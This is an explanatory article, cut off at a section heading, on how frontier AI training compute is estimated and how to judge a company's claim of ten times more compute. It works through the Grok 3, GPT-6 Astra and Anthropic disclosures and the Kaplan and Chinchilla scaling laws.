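# Training compute in the competition between frontier AI models, and how to judge a claim of ten times more

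## Training compute and why AI companies advertise it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is one of the main inputs to a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the best capability available at the time, and companies sometimes cite it when promoting a new one. OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many simple calculations at once) at its Stargate site in Texas, in the company's largest training run so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap".

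The figure of 100,000 was reported in several versions. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) attributed it to Aidan Clark, a research vice president at OpenAI, and applied it only to the first stage of training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a similar figure, which PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* gave as GPUs in the headline and as server racks in the text. A rack of the kind Huang named holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold more than seven million, which is not credible. Even the correct version counts only chips, and the number of operations also depends on how fast the chips worked and for how long.

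OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and lists its test scores beside those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Anyone who had seen both the chip count and the scores would naturally assume that the chip count explained the scores.

### What a training run is

A model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine its output for any input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. A training run sets these parameters. The software passes a batch of examples through the model, measures the error in the output, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced that error, makes the changes, and moves on to the next batch. A frontier run repeats this for weeks or months across thousands of chips. The chips must keep exchanging results,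 so spreading one run over 100,000 of them is hard to engineer as well as expensive.

Training a model consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 1e26 FLOP means 10 to the power 26 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public database on training compute, estimates that GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP and GPT-4 took 2e25. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. A single chip that sustained 1e15 FLOP/s, roughly the peak rating of Nvidia's H100, would have needed nearly ten years to train GPT-3 and more than six hundred to train GPT-4.

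The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large dataset. This produces the base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Producing the attempts takes a large part of the compute in RL. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used most of its training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI leaves it and a sister system out of its preferred estimate of growth in frontier training compute since 2018, because including them lowers the estimate from 4.2 times a year to 3.3.

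What to expect from extra compute depends a good deal on whether it went into pretraining or RL. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction error of its base models going back several years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training done on top of the base model, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the error curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI concedes that it measured the error on a small amount of text.

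Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when it runs, including any long reasoning before it answers. A developer pays for training once and for inference with every question. Inference can partly substitute for training, since a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems with no further training. The scores on OpenAI's launch page are each model's best at any level of effort. FLOP also measure inference less accurately than they measure training. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw arithmetic capacity of the chips grew only 2.6 times.

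The border between training and inference has become a little less clear. Fried reports that OpenAI said other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Those models were running inference, but for a training run, so a company can reasonably count that computation as either training or inference.

### Why compute became the currency of competition

Since about 2020, developers have had scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a base model's loss (its average error in predicting held-out text or code) to model size, the amount of data and training compute. A company can use them to estimate, before paying for a larger run, how much it will reduce the loss. Few other research investments can be forecast this way. Useful abilities follow the loss less closely, but Epoch AI attributed about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to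 2024 to greater scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities.

That judgement draws on models whose training compute differs by factors of thousands, so it doesn't show that compute can rank two rivals whose totals differ by a factor of two or three. When the difference is that small, the third of the improvement that did not come from scale can easily decide which model is better.

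AI companies can also buy compute, whereas they mostly can't buy good research ideas. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) recounts that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, largely for video games, and chip factories could switch to new designs fairly easily. AI companies could therefore turn money into training compute very quickly. Epoch AI finds that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 has come from higher spending, and less from better hardware. The current figures in its regularly updated dashboard, *Trends in AI* (2026), are consistent with this. The cost of training rises about 3.5 times a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance each year. The product is 5.2, very close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute that the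 dashboard reports. This is only a rough check, because the figures cover somewhat different periods.

A chip count such as "more than 100,000 GPUs" is also convenient to publish because it fits in a headline and reveals little to competitors. A base model's loss reveals far more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a passage quoted by thezvi that publishing this figure "took some consideration" because it gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. The approximate size of a large data center is hard to hide anyway, since Epoch AI tracks such sites using satellite images and building permits.

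A company can also cite its training compute to advertise caution. In August 2026, weeks before the Astra launch, OpenAI announced that it had temporarily slowed scaling for safety reasons, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. At the launch, according to Business Standard, Pachocki said that the company would hold back further scaling until it was more confident that it could monitor its models. OpenAI was therefore citing scale both to promote one model and to explain delaying the next, and both uses rest on the assumption that more compute brings more capability.

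### How fast training compute has grown

The standard estimate, from Epoch AI's analysis of models released up to May 2024, is that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. In its latest update, from November 5, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This amounts to a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold.

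The estimated growth rate of training compute depends somewhat on which models are in the sample. The 2024 analysis found that compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year for all notable AI models since 2010, and by 9.5 a year for notable language models between 2017 and 2024. Epoch AI interprets the faster rate as a young field catching up with the rest of AI, because growth among the largest language models fell to about 5 times a year once they had caught up around 2020. Growth at individual companies was similar, at about 5 times a year for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7 for Meta, with wide margins of error.

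Epoch AI also tested the trend by starting from GPT-3 and calculating how much compute the largest later models would have used if growth had been steady. The first three rows below are from that test. The last row applies the same calculation to Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, which had the largest known training run when Epoch AI estimated its compute.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Predicted at 4× a year | Predicted at 5× a year |
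|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3e23 | starting point | starting point |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2e25 | 1e25 | 3e25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5e25 | 4e25 | 8e25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 4e26 | 1e27 |

Each estimate falls between its two predictions. That is a good result for such a crude rule, although the compute figures are estimates and could be off by a fair amount.

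If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. At fourfold growth it takes 20 months, and at sixfold about 15. A company that announces ten times the compute of a model it released a year and a half earlier has therefore kept up with the trend, while one that does so after six months is well ahead of it.

It is unclear how long training compute can keep growing this fast. Since 2024 the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by only 2.5 times a year, half the rate of training compute. If both rates held and training runs did not get longer, the largest runs' share of new chips would have to double every year. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

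### Who competes at the end of 2026

Epoch AI lists five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX). Second Thoughts arrived at the same five in May 2026 by asking who had been able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model costs. It judged that only OpenAI and Anthropic were spending that money successfully, but conceded that it would be unwise to count Google out.

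However, a company can spend heavily on computing without having the top-ranked model. The largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Yet in mid-September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI and Anthropic held the top three places on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single measure of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first, narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These rankings don't last long. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week Astra came out, and by November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2.

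Chinese developers compete mainly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In October, the best of these on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AI companies can generally buy compute, but Chinese companies are the main exception because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

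### From a claim of ten times to an answer

Suppose that one of these companies says its new model had ten times the training compute of its last. Does that tell an outsider how much better the model is? Compute predicts capability well over long stretches of time and poorly between close rivals, so the claim has some value, and the work lies in finding out how much. It goes most easily in this order:

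1. Find out what grew tenfold, and compared with which earlier model. It may be the number of chips, the FLOP of the whole run or the FLOP of pretraining alone. Then check the figure against what is publicly known about the hardware and the length of the run.
2. Use the scaling laws to work out how far ten times the pretraining compute should lower the loss.
3. Ask what a lower loss is worth, since customers pay for completed tasks and never see the loss.
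4. Treat RL and inference separately. Ten times more compute there has effects of its own.
5. Separate compute from algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given result. A company can improve both at once, and some claims concern effective compute, the product of the two.
6. Read the benchmark table with an eye to the test setup: the software, tools, memory and reasoning budget that each model had.
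7. Compare the claim with what earlier increases of similar size delivered.
8. Consider how long any advantage will last when competitors replace their best models within weeks or months.

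## Finding out what was multiplied by ten and checking it

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, a member of its team said that the model had taken ten times the compute of Grok 2. Musk said fifteen times. The company was also advertising a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and Musk had said that Grok 2 needed fewer than 8,000, so comparing the two clusters gives a factor of more than 25. These multiples don't necessarily conflict. The tenfold figure probably referred to operations, and Musk's possibly referred to the number of chips in the two training runs. xAI did have 200,000 chips by the launch, but half of them arrived too late to contribute much to the training.

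### What can grow tenfold

Chips are the easiest thing to count, and OpenAI cited 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang congratulated OpenAI, he wrote that 400,000 GPUs would soon come online, according to 许 in *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！OpenAI Astra背后是英伟达，40万张GPU即将上线*. Huang promised only that the chips would enter service, though the news site Infobae took this as a forecast that OpenAI would train its next model at four times Astra's scale. A company needs its chips for many things besides one training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. A company's stock of chips can therefore grow tenfold while its largest training run grows much less.

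The tenfold figure for Grok 3 was most likely a multiple of pretraining FLOP. This is the most useful kind of claim for an outsider, because scaling laws take pretraining compute as an input. Tenfold is also a natural step between generations. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said on a podcast that ten times per generation seems a good number, given the engineering challenges.

Claims about RL compute are harder to interpret. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a slide suggesting that it had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The slide almost certainly compared chip time. In RL the model writes long attempts one token (a piece of text about the size of a short word) at a time, which uses the chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. xAI charged customers five times as much for a token that Grok 4 wrote as for one that it read, which gives a rough idea of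 the gap. At that ratio, if pretraining took 3e26 FLOP, the same chip time in RL would have added only about 6e25, for a total of 3.6e26. If the slide instead meant equal numbers of operations, the total would be 6e26. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5e26, lies between the two.

A company can also state the total compute for pretraining and RL together. Anthropic did this in December 2026, when it announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Such statements are rare, and this is the only recent one by a leading developer discussed here that gives a figure in FLOP.

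Parameter counts used to be public, as GPT-3's was, but leading developers now mostly keep the size of their closed models secret, so the figures in circulation are outsiders' guesses. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), whose author says he has no inside information, suggests more than ten trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, the most powerful line of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026. To work out the increase in compute from an increase in parameters, one also has to know how much the training data grew. Developers usually increase the two together, and ten times the parameters with ten times the data takes a hundred times the compute.

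Finally, a company may claim an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, as the start-up Magic has done. If a new method achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute, the next run may still use the same number of operations as the last.

The table shows how much total training compute grows under each kind of tenfold claim, assuming that RL took a tenth of the previous model's training compute.

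| What grew tenfold | Growth in total training compute | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the training run | 10× | Same type of chip, number format, efficiency of use and duration |
| Pretraining FLOP | 9.1× | RL compute unchanged |
| RL FLOP | 1.9× | Pretraining compute unchanged |
| Parameters | about 10× to 100× | Lower figure if the data stays the same, higher if it grows in proportion |
| Algorithmic efficiency | none | Same number of operations as before |

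### The baseline and the number format

Companies usually compare a new model with their own previous one, so the size of a tenfold increase depends on which model they chose. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in the same year. "Ten times GPT-5" would therefore be a smaller run than "ten times GPT-4.5", although it sounds more advanced.

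Comparisons with a rival pose a different problem because the rival's figure is usually secret. In 2024 Inflection AI announced that its model Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI had never published GPT-4's compute, so Inflection must have relied on its own estimate. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, and 40% of that is 8.4e24. But Inflection had already reported 1.0e25 for its older and weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI judged that the newer model was unlikely to have used less, so it recorded 1.0e25 for both. The percentage may have been accurate by Inflection's own estimate of GPT-4, but outsiders can't calculate the number of operations from it without knowing that estimate.

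A less obvious way to raise the FLOP count is to change the number format, which sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Most large training runs have used a 16-bit format called BF16. An 8-bit format, FP8, is less precise but faster, and a 4-bit one, FP4, is faster still. An operation counts as one FLOP in all of them. On older Nvidia chips, switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles the peak speed. An H100's peak speed, for example, rises from about 1e15 FLOP/s to about 2e15. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of frontier models from public information, gives the ratio for Nvidia's new Rubin chips as 4.4 in a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. At that ratio, a developer that already had Rubin chips and moved its training from BF16 to FP8 would need only 2.3 times as many of them to reach ten times the FLOP.

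A multiple that comes partly from coarser numbers can be fair if the training tolerates them, because the extra operations are then worth nearly as much as the old ones. But multiplying a chip count by a peak speed gives the wrong total if the speed is for a format that the developer didn't use. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) gives the speed of one Rubin Ultra chip as 100 petaflops, or 1e17 FLOP/s, which is a hundred times the H100's figure in BF16. The new figure is for FP4, however, and if each halving of the bits doubles the speed, the format alone accounts for a factor of four. Nvidia also claims a tenfold improvement for its Rubin racks over the previous generation, Blackwell, but that applies to inference per watt. For training, the company promised up to four times.

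### Counting chips and hours

There are three ways to estimate training compute from outside. The most common one uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × training time in seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Outsiders rarely know the exact value for a given run, but they can guess it fairly well, and a common assumption is 40%. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* is a reply to someone who had credited better software with a speedup of up to 20 times. It compares large training runs that have published figures and finds that utilization varied by less than a factor of two over six years. Engineers kept improving the software, but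 clusters also kept getting larger, and the extra communication between chips offset most of the gain.

For example, Transformer reports that leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of about 3.1e14 FLOP/s in BF16, so 25,000 of them running at full speed for 95 days would perform 6.4e25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 corresponds to a utilization of about 33%, which is normal. This shows that the published figures are consistent, but it isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI also worked from the hardware and the duration.

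When a company reveals the cost of a run and says nothing about the chips, one can divide the cost by the hourly price of a chip to get the number of chip-hours. This adds another uncertain quantity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Here are two reasonable interpretations of that remark:

- $40 million at $4 per H100-hour, with 30% utilization in BF16, gives about 1.1e25 FLOP.
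- $80 million at $2 per H100-hour, with 50% utilization in FP8, gives about 1.4e26 FLOP.

The second result is 13 times the first, though none of the assumptions is strange and each differs from its counterpart by a factor of two or less. Anthropic made a similar comment about its next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI estimated a similar range for it, from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. So a remark about cost can't confirm that a model had ten times the compute of another.

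### Counting parameters and tokens

The second method needs no information about hardware:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes for each parameter and token. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate, which is labeled high-precision.

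The word "active" matters because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model, has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for any one token. With 8.1 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 1.0e24 FLOP, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure. Using the total parameters would give 1.1e25, which is too high by a factor of 11. An outsider who compared the active parameters of an old model with the total parameters of a new one could therefore mistakenly find a tenfold increase.

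For open-weight models this is the most reliable method, provided the developer also states the number of tokens. For closed models both inputs are guesses. Analysts often estimate a closed model's size from its price per token, by assuming a profit margin and working out how large a model the company could serve at the implied cost. The formula also leaves out RL, which analysts have to estimate separately.

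### Working back from benchmark scores

When a developer reveals nothing useful about hardware, parameters or data, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is public. It uses each curve to estimate how much compute a model with the developer's score would normally have needed, then takes the median of these estimates. Because newer models perform better for the same compute, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

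To test this method, Epoch AI left out each model whose compute was known, one at a time, and estimated its compute from the others. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was close, at 3.4e24 FLOP against a true value of 3.0e24. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, but the true value was 1.0e24.

A typical error of a factor of 2.2 is tolerable when placing one model on a scale that covers several powers of ten. It matters much more in a ratio between two models, because both estimates contribute an error. If the errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about three, so a true tenfold increase could easily look like a threefold or thirtyfold one.

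Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on the computation they do while answering. That excludes practically every frontier model of 2026. Using the method to check a company's claim is also circular. The check is meant to show whether extra compute explains the better scores, but if the compute figure is itself derived from those scores, it will always be about as much as the results required.

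### Grok 3

Grok 3 is a good case for the hardware method, because xAI was unusually open about its cluster. The company had its first 100,000 H100s ready in early September 2024. Pretraining was over by January 2025. With 40% utilization in BF16 and a run of three months:

100,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 2 took 3.0e25 operations, so the multiple is almost exactly ten. The figure for Grok 2 also looks sound. Eight thousand H100s at the same utilization would need about 109 days to perform that many operations, a normal length for a training run. xAI showed a chart that placed Grok 2 slightly above GPT-4.

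Musk's figure of fifteen could be right for the chips or for the operations. If xAI trained Grok 2 on about 6,700 chips, which fits Musk's "fewer than 8,000", then 100,000 is fifteen times as many. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6e26 operations, which is also 15 times the figure for Grok 2. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would have to run without a break for 133 days to perform that many, from early September to the middle of January, which is just about possible. Some of the later chips may have helped, although xAI took 92 days to install the second 100,000, so they can't have been ready before December. Epoch AI lists Musk's statements among its sources for the Grok estimates, so its agreement with him isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

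The check supports the claim of ten times more compute. A range of ten to fifteen is about as precise as an outsider can get, even when the developer has disclosed the number of chips, their type and the approximate dates. Using the 200,000 chips that xAI advertised at the launch would have wrongly doubled the result.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-6 Astra, and it never claimed a particular multiple. At the press briefing, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Aidan Clark compared Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in terms of capability: tests during pretraining suggested a bigger jump than the one to Sol. Clark gave no ratio of compute. One can still work out roughly how much the cluster could have done. This takes five assumptions:

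1. OpenAI used 100,000 chips, the lower bound of what it announced.
2. They were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* points out that OpenAI did not name the type and that this detail came from Huang. Each such chip has a peak speed of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in BF16 and 5e15 in FP8.
3. Utilization was 40%.
4. All the chips worked on pretraining from start to finish.
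5. The run lasted 90 to 120 days. This is the weakest assumption. The range comes from Infobae, which gives no source for it.

Infobae also estimates that the run cost between $500 million and $1 billion, but this doesn't support the duration, because the estimate is calculated from the assumed duration. The article uses a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. At the lower price, 100,000 GPUs cost $540 million for 90 days, and at the higher price they cost just over $1 billion for 120 days.

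| Number format | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7.8e26 FLOP | 1.0e27 FLOP |
| FP8 | 1.6e27 FLOP | 2.1e27 FLOP |

So the cluster could have performed about 1e27 operations in BF16 or about 2e27 in FP8. The BF16 figure agrees with a separate rule of thumb. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025, when the H100 was standard, that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. 100,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s.

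These figures are upper limits on pretraining compute. OpenAI may have used the full 100,000 chips for only part of the run, or finished it sooner. RL would add to the total, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much there was.

A total of 1e27 FLOP would be about 48 times the training compute of GPT-4 and 16 times that of GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimates for those two models, and twice that of Grok 4. Any of these multiples could have appeared in a press release. Customers would probably most like to know the ratio to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, but there is no public figure to calculate it from.

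Astra was also not unusually large for its date. If frontier training compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-3, the largest models of September 2026 would have taken about 2e27 FLOP, and at fivefold growth about 8e27. Astra reaches the lower figure only if OpenAI trained it in FP8 for the full 120 days. A model can be "the company's largest training run so far" and still be somewhat behind the industry's trend.

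### Anthropic's figure of 1e26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their estimates with a developer's own number. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 1e26 FLOP, including RL, and some much less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the same figure that day in an essay on how to measure AI progress, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

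According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the number had a competitive downside but considered it too important to regulation to be kept secret, since some laws apply only to models above a compute threshold. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although McCandlish conceded that the company has no access to their data.

Anthropic's wording is narrower than the headlines. It covers "Most of the Claude models we released this year", some of which advanced the frontier when they came out, but not models from 2025 or the three unreleased ones in Kaplan's charts. Anthropic didn't name the models that stayed below 1e26. The figure is also for single training runs, so it leaves out the compute used for experiments. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) explains that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research,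 because a company needs enormous amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

Nesov thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8, the tier of Claude below Mythos, are probably among those under the limit. If so, the disclosure is a useful test of his earlier guess that Anthropic trained Opus 4.x with 3e26 FLOP in FP8, the work of about 50,000 H100s. That guess would have been too high by a factor of at least three.

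After the announcement Nesov revised the guess, and the revision shows where an estimate of this kind can go wrong. The old version had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. The new one has 450 billion and 60. In the formula:

- Old: 6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0e26 FLOP
- New: 6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3e25 FLOP

Nesov now also supposes that Anthropic trained in BF16, on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s. Half as many chips running at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations, so the two methods still agree, but they also agreed before the disclosure, when both were wrong. An analyst who chooses the hardware and the model size to fit together will get consistent answers whether or not they are correct. The new version is no better confirmed than the old one, since Nesov adjusted it to fit Anthropic's statement.

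The result also bears on Astra. Calculating from the size of a company's cluster gives the compute it could have used to train a model, and Anthropic evidently chose to use much less than that for Claude. OpenAI's statement about Astra is better evidence than such a calculation because it concerns the chips in an actual run, but the real total could still be well below 1e27.

In the spring of 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos with around 1e27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this guess. It is ten times the 1e26 limit in Anthropic's announcement, but the announcement covers only "most" models, and the largest ones are the most likely exceptions. By a rough count, Anthropic released six models in 2026 in the Mythos family and its general-access version, Fable,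 and seven other Claude models: Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Most of the thirteen could be under 1e26 even if every Mythos and Fable model was far above it. Nesov suspects that Opus 5.5 also exceeded the limit, in which case "most" would be true only if this list is missing a couple of smaller releases.

Nesov's working figure for Fable 5 is 3e26 in BF16, a third of Greenblatt's for Mythos. Another estimate starts from the guess that Mythos has ten trillion parameters. If one in eight is active for any token, as Nesov assumes for models of this kind, Mythos has 1.25 trillion active parameters. The formula then gives 5.6e26 FLOP with 60 tokens per active parameter, and 1.1e27 with 120. All of these figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement, but there is little evidence for any of them. Their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because everyone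 was reasoning from the hardware that Anthropic could have had.

Even a developer's own total can be ambiguous, because models increasingly share training. Nesov believes that OpenAI and Anthropic both keep pretraining a base model after releasing a first version of it, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, its compute could mean either the amount added since Fable 5 or the total from the beginning, which could be many times larger. He also suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the outputs of a Mythos model. If it did, Anthropic could truthfully report a small total for Opus 4.8 that leaves out the much larger run used to train the Mythos model.

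## What ten times the pretraining compute does to prediction error

If pretraining compute did grow tenfold, the most predictable result is a lower loss. A base model gives every possible next token a probability at each position in a text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.82 means that the right token typically got a probability of e^−1.82, or about 16%. Researchers forecast the loss of a large training run by fitting a scaling law to many smaller runs and extrapolating.

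### The power law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. (The first two authors are the Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish who later published Anthropic's figure of 1e26.) They found that when a developer divides compute well between model size and data, the loss follows a simple power law:

L = (K / C)^0.050

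C is the training compute and K is a fitted constant, which cancels out when comparing two runs. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Under this law, every tenfold increase in compute has the same effect, however large the models already are.

That can't continue forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their law must fail by comparing it with another of their equations, which gives the lowest loss that a given amount of data allows. They calculated that the two start to conflict at about 9e23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7, but warned that the location could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP, was below that point, and GPT-4 was well above it. At 3e25 FLOP the law gives a loss of 1.40, which is lower than Kaplan and colleagues thought possible, so the 11% is not a usable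 forecast for a frontier model.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with an explicit floor to more than 400 training runs. Researchers usually call it the Chinchilla law, after a model in the same paper:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the minimum loss, which remains because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is too small to represent every pattern in language, and B/D^β is the loss added because it has seen too little text. The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

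The fitted constants are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. The paper's main text rounds them, and rounding β to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The two papers also differ on how to divide additional compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each by roughly 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. Much of the difference between the recommendations seems to have arisen because the 2020 study used small models and didn't count the parameters that store the vocabulary.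 *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) simulated training runs from the Chinchilla formula under those two conditions and arrived at nearly the 2020 recommendation.

### Where the figure of 30% comes from

Pretraining compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget a developer can only add parameters by giving up tokens. Adding 1% to N lowers the size term by about α percent of its value, while taking 1% from D raises the data term by about β percent of its value. At the best split these two effects cancel:

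α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

This holds for every budget, so as compute grows, the size term and the data term shrink by the same factor.

Now let compute grow tenfold. The parameters grow by a factor n and the tokens by a factor d, with n × d = 10. For both terms to shrink equally, n^α must equal d^β. Solving the two equations gives

n = 10^(β/(α+β)) and d = 10^(α/(α+β))

and each term shrinks by the factor

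n^−α = 10^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the constants above, αβ/(α+β) is 0.155 and the factor is 0.70. Ten times the compute, spent on 2.9 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens, therefore removes 30% of the reducible loss. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) writes the same relationship in terms of compute alone: L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7.

### From 3e25 to 3e26 FLOP

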